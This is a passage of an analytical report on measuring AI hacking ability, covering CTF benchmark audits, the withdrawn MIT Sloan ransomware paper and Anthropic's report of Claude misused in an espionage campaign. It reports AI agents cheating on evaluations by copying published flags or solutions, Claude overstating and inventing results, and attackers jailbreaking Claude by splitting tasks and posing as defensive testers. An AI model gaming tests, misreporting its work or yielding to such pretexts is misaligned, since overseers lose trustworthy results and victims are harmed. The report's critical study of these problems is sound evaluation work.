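All three models were old by the time the study appeared in 2026, and the $3 limit ended many attempts early, so the 6.3% is not an estimate of what AI can do now. The finding that agents with web access do copy public answers still matters, but how much contamination adds to scores remains unknown.

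### Checking how an agent got the flag

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, tested stronger models and examined every run. They made 1,435 attempts on 240 challenges from Cybench and three other benchmarks, using six models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Their auditing system, CTF-Abacus, works as follows:

1. Software arranges the agent's commands and their results in time order.
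2. An AI judge labels each step with a stage of an attack and picks out the first step that really exploited the target, if there was one.
3. Software finds where the flag first appeared: on the target, on an outside website or in the model's own reasoning.
4. The system counts the flag as backed by an exploit only if the exploit came first and the flag then appeared on the target.
5. People review every flag that first appeared in the model's reasoning.

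The agents obtained 1,056 flags, which break down roughly like this:

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated exploit | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the model's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Task exposed the flag | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Other | 3 | 0.3% |

The share backed by a demonstrated exploit ranged from 62% on Cybench to 87% on the highest benchmark. Recalling or looking up answers played only a small part. The larger problem was challenges that exposed their own flags, which designers can fix without knowing what a model was trained on. The worst example is Robust CBC, the Cybench challenge that took human contestants longest, at almost 25 hours. All six models got its exposed flag without carrying out the intended attack.

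The 72.9% is a strict count because it excludes the 115 flags that models worked out in their reasoning, for example by solving a puzzle without running any code, which is a real ability. Some "exposed" flags may also come from beginners' challenges in which the whole task is to find a badly hidden string. Milner and colleagues accept that even a human reviewer can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut on very easy challenges.

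The labels depend on AI judges, which can make mistakes or favour models from their own family. Milner and colleagues therefore used two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their main results use the labels from Claude, which was also one of the models tested. Security researchers rejudged 92 cases without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an exploit was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that there was no exploit. Applying those error rates to the table would lower the share backed by an exploit from 73% to about 70%. The sample is small, but the judges' mistakes probably don't explain most of the gap between flags and exploits.

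Counting only demonstrated exploits lowered each model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. These must be percentage points, because the overall success rate fell from about 76% of usable runs to 55%. The rank correlation between the old and new orderings of the models was 0.60, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. It ranged from −0.06 on one benchmark to 0.88 on Cybench. All six models lost similar amounts, so the order probably changed because their original scores were close. A lead of a few points on one of these benchmarks is poor evidence that one model is better than another.

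Milner and colleagues' set-up could also make models look weak. In one Cybench run, a technical fault prevented Claude Opus 4.8 from connecting to the website it was supposed to attack, which made an honest solve impossible. The model looked up the organisers' solution and got the flag from there, and flag matching alone would have counted this as a success.

### From a headline score to a verified score

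*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of the security firm dreadnode, shows how much auditing can change a ranking. The study gave 22 models web access and one attempt at each of 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. An AI judge, pattern-matching software and human reviewers then checked the logs for shortcuts, such as searching for a published solution or looking for the flag in the test's own files.

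The headline score is the share of challenges for which the agent submitted the right flag. The verified score leaves out any success that involved a shortcut:

verified score = (successes − successes with a shortcut) ÷ challenges

Claude Opus 4.8 submitted 19 correct flags, for a headline score of 19 ÷ 23 = 83%. Eleven of those successes involved a shortcut, so its verified score is (19 − 11) ÷ 23 = 35%. The next table compares this model with four others. The last column shows results for agents prompted to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or solution.

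| Model | Headline score | Verified score | Verified score with rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87% | 65% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83% | 48% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83% | 35% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 43% | 39% |

Of the 22 models, Claude Opus 4.8 ties for second place on the headline score and comes eighth on the verified score. When the prompt includes the rules, it comes first, with 20 clean solves. It could solve most of these challenges honestly but had taken an easier route when nobody forbade it. A copied answer therefore doesn't show whether a model could have solved the challenge itself, and a verified score that counts it as a failure can greatly understate the model's ability. Measuring that ability requires rerunning the challenge in a way that prevents copying.

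Some of the changes in the table are noise. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four challenges, or 17 percentage points, by chance. Claude Opus 4.8's rise from 8 clean solves to 20 is well outside that range, but Claude Opus 4.6's fall from 15 to 12 is within it.

Across all the models, 37.1% of successes involved a shortcut when the prompt set no rules. The average verified score rose from 26.1% to 36.0% when the prompt prohibited shortcuts. In the CTFusion experiment, agents solved fewer challenges when told not to use any pre-trained knowledge, but a narrower ban would have better tested whether models were relying on known solutions.

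The 37.1% and CAISI's 0.3% measure different things. CAISI reported confirmed cases as a share of all runs, including failures, and most of its models were older. Kouremetis and colleagues reported a share of successful runs only, gave agents dedicated search tools, and treated a search for a solution as a shortcut even if the agent might have succeeded without it.

Test conditions also change how often a model looks for shortcuts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a 14.1% rate of shortcut attempts for GPT-5.4 in AISI's cyber tests. When Kouremetis and colleagues set no rules, the same model tried shortcuts on 56.5% of challenges.

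AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) found that every model it checked attempted shortcuts at least sometimes. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to its knowledge no undetected shortcut has inflated its published results. It can't guarantee this, because its automated monitor may miss cases and asking a model what it did doesn't reliably reveal a shortcut.

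Companies disclose less. In the reports that Kouremetis and colleagues read, none of the four companies that evaluate hacking ability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) said it had checked those results for shortcuts. Anthropic removed runs that used shortcuts from Claude Opus 4.7's software engineering scores, but its report described no similar check for the hacking scores.

### What each remedy costs

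Clear rules in the prompt are the easiest way to reduce shortcuts, but they don't stop all of them. Under the strictest prompt that Kouremetis and colleagues tried, 11 of 185 successes still involved a shortcut. Blocking internet access is more reliable, but real attackers use search engines and public tools, so the test then measures only part of an attacker's ability. It also doesn't stop models from finding flags left inside the test.

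Live contests offer new challenges, but each happens only once. Testers can't repeat a run to see how much the score varies, and they can't give next year's model the same test under the same conditions. Differences in difficulty between contests can also look like changes in ability. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding recent ones from current contests and newly published vulnerabilities.

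Entering AI agents in a contest can also distort it for the human competitors. CTFusion limited this by entering all its agents as a single team and passing on only the first correct flag for each challenge.

Private test suites can be reused for longer because their answers don't appear online. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on its hardest private tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% late that year. Cybench scores rose steeply over the same period. The rise on private tasks is good evidence that models were improving, since public write-ups can't explain it. But Irregular says better scaffolds contributed, and its figures average different models at different dates, so the rise doesn't measure any single model's progress.

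When tasks are private, outsiders have to trust the tester. Irregular publishes only aggregate results, so outsiders can't check its tasks for exposed flags, missing files or scoring errors, all of which researchers have found in public benchmarks. Irregular also works with the companies whose models it tests, including OpenAI, so it has an interest in keeping them as clients. As a security firm, it also benefits when people take AI attacks seriously. Neither interest shows that its numbers are wrong, but an independent auditor with access to the tasks could determine whether they are.

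Published traces would let outsiders see how an agent obtained each flag. But traces contain the solutions, so publishing them makes the answers easier to copy and may add them to the next model's training data. Companies may also withhold a model's reasoning. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

Reading traces also takes a lot of work. The dreadnode study produced about 168,000 messages from 23 challenges. CAISI warns that manual review can take too long and that spot checks can miss rare shortcuts, so it recommends AI tools to help human reviewers. Milner and colleagues tried a quicker method, a keyword search of the command that first revealed the flag. The search picked out 28% of the genuine exploits and 29% of the unsupported flags, so it didn't help tell them apart.

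*Excess Separability* proposes an easier way to detect contamination. Before releasing a benchmark, its designers write tasks in similar pairs, randomly choose one from each pair to publish, and keep the other secret. Later, they run a model on both sets. Random selection makes the two sets equally hard on average, so a higher score on the published set is evidence that publication helped. This would have avoided the main weakness of CTFusion, whose live contests may have been harder. However, the designers must write twice as many tasks and keep half of them secret.

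### When the best models reach the top of the scale

A benchmark can stop being useful once models solve nearly all of its tasks, even if nobody copies an answer. According to Irregular, the top Cybench score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, though some of the results behind that trend cover only part of the benchmark. Kouremetis and colleagues write that in 2026 Anthropic reported a success rate near 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and called Cybench "saturated". Benchmarks for vulnerability discovery have the same problem, as Epoch AI's inventory showed.

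If one model solved 38 of Cybench's 40 challenges and another solved all 40, the exact 95% confidence intervals for their success rates would be 83% to 99% and 91% to 100%. The intervals overlap heavily, so the result would be weak evidence that the second model is better. A third model that could solve much harder challenges would also score 40 out of 40, so a flat line at the top of a chart of Cybench scores doesn't show whether progress has slowed.

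Kouremetis and colleagues object that Anthropic based its claim of saturation on raw scores without checking the transcripts. That is a fair criticism of using the scores as evidence of ability. But if the best models all submit nearly every flag, flag matching can't separate them, whether they solved the challenges or copied the flags. Auditing the transcripts can restore some differences between the models' scores, as it did in the dreadnode results, but those differences partly reflect which models take shortcuts.

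Harder tests still separate the best models. Irregular's challenges, which target current products, separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, but outsiders can't rerun that comparison.

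## The withdrawn MIT Sloan paper on AI and ransomware

Benchmarks measure what models can do in tests, not how often criminals use AI in real attacks. In 2025, the claim that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks spread widely. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. The 80% figure came from a working paper that MIT's business school later took down. The paper's own tables make clear that it had not measured how many attacks used AI.

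### How the paper reached 80%

In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) counted 2,811 ransomware events and attributed 2,272 (80.83%) to groups they described as using AI. They got the 2,272 by adding up all the attacks they recorded for eight groups in 2024. Two of the four authors belonged to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at the business school, and two worked for the security company Safe Security.

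| Group | Attacks counted | Source cited for the group |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory, June 2023 |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory, August 2024 |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks by Akira in 2025 |
| Black Basta | 189 | US government advisory |
| ALPHV | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's post on stopping Cactus |
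| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's notice of one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's analysis of FunkSec's alleged use of AI |

The mistake was to treat a description of a group as a fact about every attack it carried out. Suppose one LockBit attacker asked a chatbot to polish one email, in one attack. The method would count all 815 LockBit attacks as AI attacks. The share that the paper's title refers to is really this:

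share of attacks using AI = (815 × p₁ + 548 × p₂ + …) ÷ 2,811

Here p₁ is the fraction of LockBit's attacks that used AI, p₂ is the fraction for RansomHub, and so on for every group in the total. Siegel and colleagues measured none of these fractions. Their method in effect sets the fraction to 1 for the eight groups in the table and 0 for every other group. If each of the eight had used AI in only one attack and no other group had used it, the true share would be 8 ÷ 2,811, or 0.3%, but the method would still have produced 80.83%.

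The total of 2,811 attacks also seems to cover only ten groups, not ransomware as a whole. A later table in the paper gives yearly figures for ten groups, and its 2024 column adds up to exactly 2,811. The 2,272 figure leaves out two of these groups, Play (340 attacks) and Medusa (199). But the table describes all ten as "AI-associated", which would make the share 100%. The paper also dates the 2,811 attacks to 2023–2024, although the same table lists another 2,751 for 2023.

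### What the cited sources contain

LockBit and RansomHub account for 1,363 of the 2,272 attacks, or 60%. For LockBit, the paper cites *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors*, an advisory by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and foreign partners. The advisory lists almost 40 free tools that LockBit attackers had used, such as password extractors and remote-access programs, none of which is an AI tool. It mentions AI once, in general advice to train staff about phishing, because systems such as ChatGPT make fake emails harder to spot. The advisory also came out in June 2023, so it can't be evidence of how LockBit worked in 2024.

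The RansomHub citation is no better, because CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2024) does not mention AI. It describes how the group's attackers break in, move through a network, steal data and encrypt files, and lists the tools they use. The attackers got exploit code from public websites.

Of the remaining citations, the page cited for Akira is a forecast about 2025, so it is not evidence about attacks in 2024. The citation for FunkSec is the most relevant, but the group's 74 attacks are under 3% of the total.

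Siegel and colleagues give some other support by including all eight groups in a table of 29 "AI-powered threat actors", for which they cite a Microsoft blog post and a public list on GitHub. The table lists the kinds of attack each group carries out, but not what the group used AI for, when, or how anyone found out.

The paper also describes ordinary automation as AI in places. For example, it attributes LockBit's encryption of files at night and on weekends to AI models, though a person or a simple timer could choose those hours. Another example is the self-spreading malware WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017.

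The paper makes a similar mistake with phishing. It states that AI-generated phishing emails have increased by over 1,000% since 2022, but the title of the press release it cites reports a 1,265% rise in all phishing emails since ChatGPT's launch, whether or not AI wrote them.

### Objections and withdrawal

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Beaumont objected that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, and that this description was untrue of many groups Beaumont monitored. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, objected that a group seemed to count as an AI user if it was known to use AI "for anything in any capacity", and that the paper never explained how its authors knew even that.

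Both objections to the method are right, and anyone can check them against the paper. Hutchins added that several of the groups the paper cited had stopped operating before 2023. That criticism applies to the paper's examples of "AI-powered" ransomware, which include older groups such as Maze and Conti. It doesn't affect the 80% figure, because all eight groups in that count have attacks listed for both 2023 and 2024.

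The LockBit advisory mentions AI in its advice on phishing, so Beaumont overstated the point in writing that "CISA never said AI anywhere" (quoted in Pivot to AI's *MIT releases, then quietly removes, nonsense AI cybersecurity paper*, 2025). Beaumont was still right that the advisory is not evidence that LockBit used AI.

The claim that these groups did not use AI is harder to check. Beaumont and Hutchins's testimony deserves some weight because they tracked many of the groups professionally. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* reproduces a passage in which Beaumont wrote that companies investigating break-ins still blamed the classic causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices at the edge of a network. But an attacker can buy a stolen password and then have a chatbot write the scripts for the rest of the attack. Investigators would correctly record the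 password as the way in and might never learn about the chatbot.

*Beyond the Hype*, by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, gives an economic reason to doubt a figure as high as 80%. It argues that most cybercriminals are followers who gain little from innovating while their existing methods still make money. That makes rapid adoption by nearly every large group in 2024 less likely. The argument weakens as AI tools get cheaper and easier to use, so it is weak evidence about adoption in late 2026.

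Critics also pointed to commercial ties. Safe Security sells an AI security product and, according to Pivot to AI, used the paper as evidence of the problem the product was meant to solve. Beaumont pointed out links between MIT academics and the company. Techzine reports that two MIT professors sat on Safe Security's board and that the company was funding the collaboration. The paper's title page identifies the two Safe Security employees, but the paper doesn't mention funding or board seats. It also recommends AI tools for measuring cyber risk and cites a Safe Security blog post about the company's own product. These interests are a reason to check the figure carefully, but the reason to reject it is how the authors counted.

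By 3 November 2025, MIT Sloan had removed the paper and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel, who directs the MIT group, told reporters that the main points were that AI use in ransomware attacks was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare now. The second point nearly concedes the critics' case, because the paper's title gave a figure of 80%, as if the measurement had already been done.

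No revised version seems to have appeared. MIT Sloan removed the figure from its article about the research, now titled *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense* (Church). In May 2026, the editor's note on that article still described the paper as being updated. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025), which covers the quarter of the withdrawal, mentions neither the withdrawal nor a revision.

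### How the claim grew as it spread

The number stayed close to 80% throughout, but the claim attached to it became stronger:

1. In the body of the paper, 80.83% of events "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". This is a statement about groups.
2. In the paper's summary, "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". The statement is now about attacks, and AI has become their cause.
3. In September 2025, MIT Sloan published its article under a headline that Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware* gives as "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". A repost by Notaspampeanas, *MIT researchers found 80% of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence*, preserves the original text, in which AI "powered" the attacks.
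4. On 11 September, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, assured readers of a security trade site that "This statistic isn't theoretical". The article added that attackers were deploying AI agents able to run whole ransomware campaigns on their own.
5. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* turned the figure round.

TechRadar's version introduced a new error. The other 20% were attacks by Play and Medusa. Siegel and colleagues had left those two groups out of the count, but had not found that they operated without AI.

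Readers of the trade press were unlikely to notice any of this, because the articles gave the sample size (2,800 attacks) and MIT's name but not the method. Rosenquist (2025), in *Artificial intelligence used in 80% of ransomware attacks*, and the MIT group's own *Newsletter #59* (2025) did link to the paper, so their readers could find the full method while the paper was online.

The claim continued to circulate after the paper was withdrawn. According to Pixel Envy, the same TechRadar journalist wrote both the original story and the one about the withdrawal, and the second neither mentions nor links to the first. TechRadar's original story still had no correction in March 2026, and Sivesind's article was still online in July 2026. The 80% figure is worth tracing back when it appears in a later document, because several of these pages look independent but all depend on the same count.

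### What a sound estimate would need

Researchers who want to know how many attacks use AI have to classify each attack, because classifying by group is unreliable, especially in ransomware. LockBit rents its software to criminals called affiliates, who carry out the attacks. CISA describes these affiliates as numerous and unconnected, with methods that vary significantly, so evidence that one affiliate used AI is little reason to think another did. Affiliates also change groups, and RansomHub recruited some from LockBit and ALPHV. After someone leaked LockBit's software-building kit in 2022, people outside the group could use it too.

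The researchers also need a definition of AI use that applies to a single attack. A criminal might have a chatbot translate a ransom note, have a model write part of the malware, or let an agent choose and run commands inside the victim's network. Only the last case can fairly be called "AI-driven". A study should count each kind of use separately, because one combined percentage would hide the difference.

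Each classification then needs forensic evidence, such as malware that contacts a language model, logs of an agent's commands, or chat records from a seized computer. Much AI use leaves no trace on the victim's machines. A ransom note translated by AI, for example, looks like any other. AI companies have records of some of the use that victims can't see, and they draw on these records in threat reports such as Anthropic's 2025 report of an AI-run espionage campaign.

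NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* recounts how security analysts mistook a university prototype for real malware. The prototype does not work outside a laboratory. Finding AI-powered code therefore does not prove that anyone has used it in an attack.

A percentage also depends on the sampling frame, the list of attacks from which researchers draw their cases. Siegel and colleagues did not explain where their 2,811 events came from. A common source is leak sites, where gangs publish the names and stolen data of victims who refuse to pay. CISA warns that these sites omit victims who paid and may list an attack months after it happened. By early 2023, LockBit's sites had named 1,653 alleged victims worldwide, while the FBI counted about 1,700 LockBit attacks in the United States alone. If gangs that use AI collect ransoms more often, a sample drawn from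 leak sites would understate AI's share of attacks.

Finally, the researchers have to report the cases they could not settle. France's cybersecurity agency did this for a simpler question in CISA's LockBit advisory. It had handled 80 LockBit alerts, and in about 13% of them it could neither confirm nor rule out a breach. The same approach would work for AI use. Suppose investigators examine 200 attacks, find evidence of AI in 30, rule it out in 50 and can't tell in the other 120:

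lowest possible share = 30 ÷ 200 = 15%

highest possible share = (30 + 120) ÷ 200 = 75%

These numbers are invented, but a real study could easily have a range this wide. Examining more attacks would not narrow the range without better evidence about each one. Dropping the unsettled attacks would give 30 ÷ 80, or 38%, which looks precise but assumes that AI was as common in those attacks as in the settled ones.

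Incident-level data does exist, some of it from the same MIT group. Newsletter #61 describes a study by Stuart Madnick and Angelica Marotta of more than 70 documented AI-related cyber incidents from 2023 to 2025, which they collected to examine how well the UN's cybercrime treaty deals with AI. These cases can show what attackers do with AI, but the collection contains no ordinary attacks for comparison, so it can't be used to calculate the share of attacks that involve AI. It also includes only incidents that people noticed and wrote up. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. This evidence is more recent, but it gives only the direction of change, not the share.

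## Anthropic's 2025 report of an AI-run espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a spying campaign in which the company's model, Claude, did most of the hands-on hacking. The report is much more specific than the MIT paper about what the AI did, but nearly all of its account depends on Anthropic's own records of requests to Claude, which outsiders can't read.

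### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it and banning accounts. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

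The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several instances of Claude. The attackers also told Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive testing. A typical attack went like this:

1. A person entered a target.
2. Claude scanned the target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote an exploit and tested whether it would work.
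3. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
4. Claude broke in and collected passwords and certificates. A person authorised their use on other machines.
5. Claude searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. A person decided what to steal.
6. Claude wrote notes so that the attackers could resume later or hand over to another team.

The attackers mostly used open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and little custom malware.

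Claude often overstated its results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That was a fair judgement about 2025 models, but the OpenAI models that broke into the Zero Energy range in 2026 had no human help.

In its summary post, which has the same title as the report, Anthropic adds that people made "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The post originally overstated Claude's speed roughly a thousandfold, at thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

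### How to calculate a share of the work

The report's best-known claim is that Claude did 80–90% of "all tactical work" independently. The summary post applies the same percentage to "the campaign", which is a broader claim because a campaign also includes choosing targets and building the framework. Anthropic inferred the percentage from the pace of activity, the volume of requests and "activity patterns", but published no formula.

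One way to measure Claude's share of the work would be to count actions. If Claude ran 5,000 commands and a person made five decisions, Claude's share would be 99.9%, but this method would give a routine scan the same weight as the decision to attack a government agency.

Another method is to compare working time. The report gives two examples. In the first, Claude worked for 1–4 hours and a person for 2–10 minutes. In the second, Claude worked for 2–6 hours and a person for 5–20 minutes. The lowest and highest shares that fit these ranges are:

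lowest: 60 minutes ÷ (60 + 10) = 86%

highest: 240 minutes ÷ (240 + 2) = 99%

Most of that range is above 80–90%, so Anthropic probably counted something else or included other human work.

A third method is to estimate how much human labour Claude replaced. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said he thought the campaign would have taken about ten people without Claude. If one or two operators ran it with Claude, then Claude replaced 80–90% of the labour. That matches the published figure, but Anthropic hasn't said that it used this method, and the figure of ten people is itself an estimate.

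Claude's share of the work also depends on whether building the framework counts. People built it, and Klein called that the hardest part of the system. As a hypothetical example, suppose Claude worked for 300 hours, people supervised it for 15, and people spent 200 hours building the framework. Claude's share is 300 ÷ 315, or 95%, without the framework, but 300 ÷ 515, or 58%, with it. "Tactical work" and "the campaign" therefore need separate figures.

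All of these methods measure effort rather than useful results, so an hour Claude spent on passwords that didn't work would count as AI work. The report supports the claim that Claude did most of the hands-on work while people approved the main steps, but it doesn't support a number as precise as 80–90%.

### What a provider can see

A scaffold such as Claude Code returns each command's output to the model, so the provider's logs can contain both the commands and the target's responses. These logs are good evidence of what people asked the model to do and what it did.

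Anthropic acknowledges that the logs don't cover what the attackers did without Claude. AI's share of the work would look too high in the logs if people wrote some of the exploits by hand, and too low if the attackers also used another company's model.

| Statement | Support from Claude's logs | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude scanned networks and wrote exploits | Strong | An outside review of the same logs |
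| An intrusion succeeded | Good, if the output contains private data from the target | The victim's own records |
| AI did 80–90% of the tactical work | Weak, because the logs omit work done without Claude | The attackers' computers |
| The attackers worked for the Chinese state | Weak without other intelligence | Evidence from governments or firms that track the group |
| Attackers use other companies' models in the same way | None | Those companies' logs |

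Anthropic doesn't explain how it confirmed the successful intrusions. It notified affected organisations, so some may have helped confirm them, but the report doesn't mention any victim's records.

The evidence for Chinese state involvement is partly circumstantial. Klein told CyberScoop that the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that the targets would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers also mostly worked from 9am to 6pm, took weekends off and appeared inactive on a Chinese holiday. Klein said Anthropic had other evidence it could not disclose. The overlaps could be strong evidence, but no one can judge them without seeing the details. The working hours and days off are much weaker evidence, because many people in China keep the same schedule and an attacker could imitate it.

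Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner might catch them, and suggested that they wanted publicity. Later evidence makes the choice look less odd. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong holding attackers' logs and stolen source code. The attackers had used Claude Code alongside the Chinese model DeepSeek.

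A provider also sees only the misuse it detects. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That sample leaves out attackers who avoided detection, and they may well be the most skilled.

### Missing technical indicators

Security researchers objected most to the lack of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that defenders can search for, such as an attacker's server address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. If Anthropic had published a server address, a bank could have searched its own network records for that address. A match from September 2025 would have been evidence from outside Anthropic.

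Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised the MIT paper, wrote that the report contained no indicators and nothing defenders could act on. He added that the techniques were "off-the-shelf" and that existing security products could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up compared with standard tools, how often people had intervened and how reliable the results were. According to a BleepingComputer article in the AI Incident Database, Anthropic did not answer the outlet's requests for technical information, and the researcher Daniel Card dismissed the report as "marketing guff".

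Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public. Companies often have good reasons to withhold indicators, because publication can warn attackers to change their servers, expose victims or disrupt an investigation. Private sharing lets the recipients protect themselves and check the claims, but other readers learn nothing from those checks unless a recipient publishes the results.

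These reasons don't explain all the omissions. Anthropic could have explained how it arrived at its 80–90% figure, or how many intrusions "a handful" was, without helping an attacker. An SC Media commentary put the success rate at about 10–17%, which assumes three to five successes among 30 targets. Like any incident report, Anthropic's would lack a comparison group even if it gave an exact count.

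Anthropic had a commercial interest in the story, since the report recommends AI for cyber defence. But it also admitted that criminals had misused its product and that Claude had made things up, which it would probably have left out of a pure advertisement. The absence of indicators makes the account hard to check, but is not evidence that it is false.

### Incidents in 2026 with more than one source

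According to SC Media's commentary, no government intelligence agency had yet publicly supported the attribution of GTG-1002. Public evidence is stronger for several incidents from the following year, but it can't confirm the details of the 2025 campaign.

*Vibe Hacking*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, describes a group that broke into six Mexican government bodies with Claude's help between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. The attackers had left a server exposed that contained their conversations with the AI agent. Trend Micro used indicators published in another report on the same attacks to confirm that both reports concerned the same group.

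Some details of the Mexican campaign closely resemble Anthropic's account of GTG-1002. In both, the operators claimed to be running an authorised test, and the agent kept notes so that it could resume work. These similarities make Anthropic's description more believable, because Trend Micro's evidence came from the attackers' own server. But the Mexican campaign's operators used the agent mainly as an assistant and corrected it when it went off course. In some cases the agent found no way to move through a well-secured network, and the attack failed.

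Three companies documented parts of a Russian campaign that spied on travellers through hotel Wi-Fi. In July 2026, the security firm ReliaQuest reported fake Microsoft login pages. Microsoft (2026) then described the redirected traffic, described the malware and published a server address. It attributed the campaign to part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described how the operators used Claude, including agents that rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it.

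The evidence that this campaign happened is therefore much stronger than the evidence for GTG-1002. The evidence about AI's role is less independent. Microsoft concluded that AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations, but it thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation. Anthropic's report includes indicators of compromise for this case and others, so the company had begun to publish the kind of detail critics wanted in 2025. Indicators can help a victim confirm a break-in, but they rarely show how much of the work a model did.

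In another case, the Israeli security firm Dream reported in August 2026 that a team of AI agents had stolen passwords and personnel records from an Asian government. Blanchard and Satter (2026), in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, report that, a day later, Taiwan's digital ministry acknowledged AI-assisted attacks on its agencies. Dream emphasised how the agents worked together, while the ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI assistance. Dream refused to share its data with Reuters, so outsiders can't tell which description is more accurate.

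The most recent case involves Artex, an open-source hacking tool that takes instructions in plain language. According to the security firm Arete, the FBI issued an alert on 13 November with indicators and descriptions of how attackers use it. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report from 4 December that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using Artex against several agencies. The alleged targets include sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. CISA declined to comment, and the White House and FBI did not immediately respond. Defenders can check the indicators in the FBI's alert, but the alert doesn't confirm who used Artex in these breaches.

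### How one report became an accepted fact

Descriptions of GTG-1002 became less accurate as they spread. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) called it a "fully automated cyberattack", although Klein told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". CyberScoop wrote that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had reported roughly 30 targets and only a handful of breaches. The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote that Claude had executed 80–90% of "the operation", and Anthropic's own summary had similarly applied the figure to the whole campaign.

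By August 2026, writers were using the case as background for other arguments. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US government contractor Booz Allen, opens with Anthropic's account of a campaign "conducted almost entirely by AI". It treats the case as the start of a shift from AI that assists hackers to AI that does the hacking. Its other examples include a July 2026 incident that began in a model evaluation. In this passage, Booz Allen names Anthropic as its source but does not mention the fabricated results or the dispute over missing indicators.

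The retellings by Axios, Booz Allen and the law firm Paul, Weiss add no evidence about GTG-1002, because they all rely on Anthropic's account. If Anthropic misread its logs, all three could have repeated the mistake. A forecaster who counted them as separate confirmations would be counting the same logs several times. CyberScoop's interview with Klein added useful details, but Klein worked for Anthropic, so those details aren't independent evidence either.

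In its own separate experiments, Booz Allen had 18 models attack a realistic company network. It scored them on the network's logs rather than the models' claims, which avoids the problem that Claude's exaggerations caused for the attackers in 2025. In the original round of tests, all but one of the models got into the network, and one completed every stage of the attack. These results are evidence of what models could do in 2026, but not of how much of the 2025 campaign Claude carried out.

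## RAND's randomised trial of AI help for attackers

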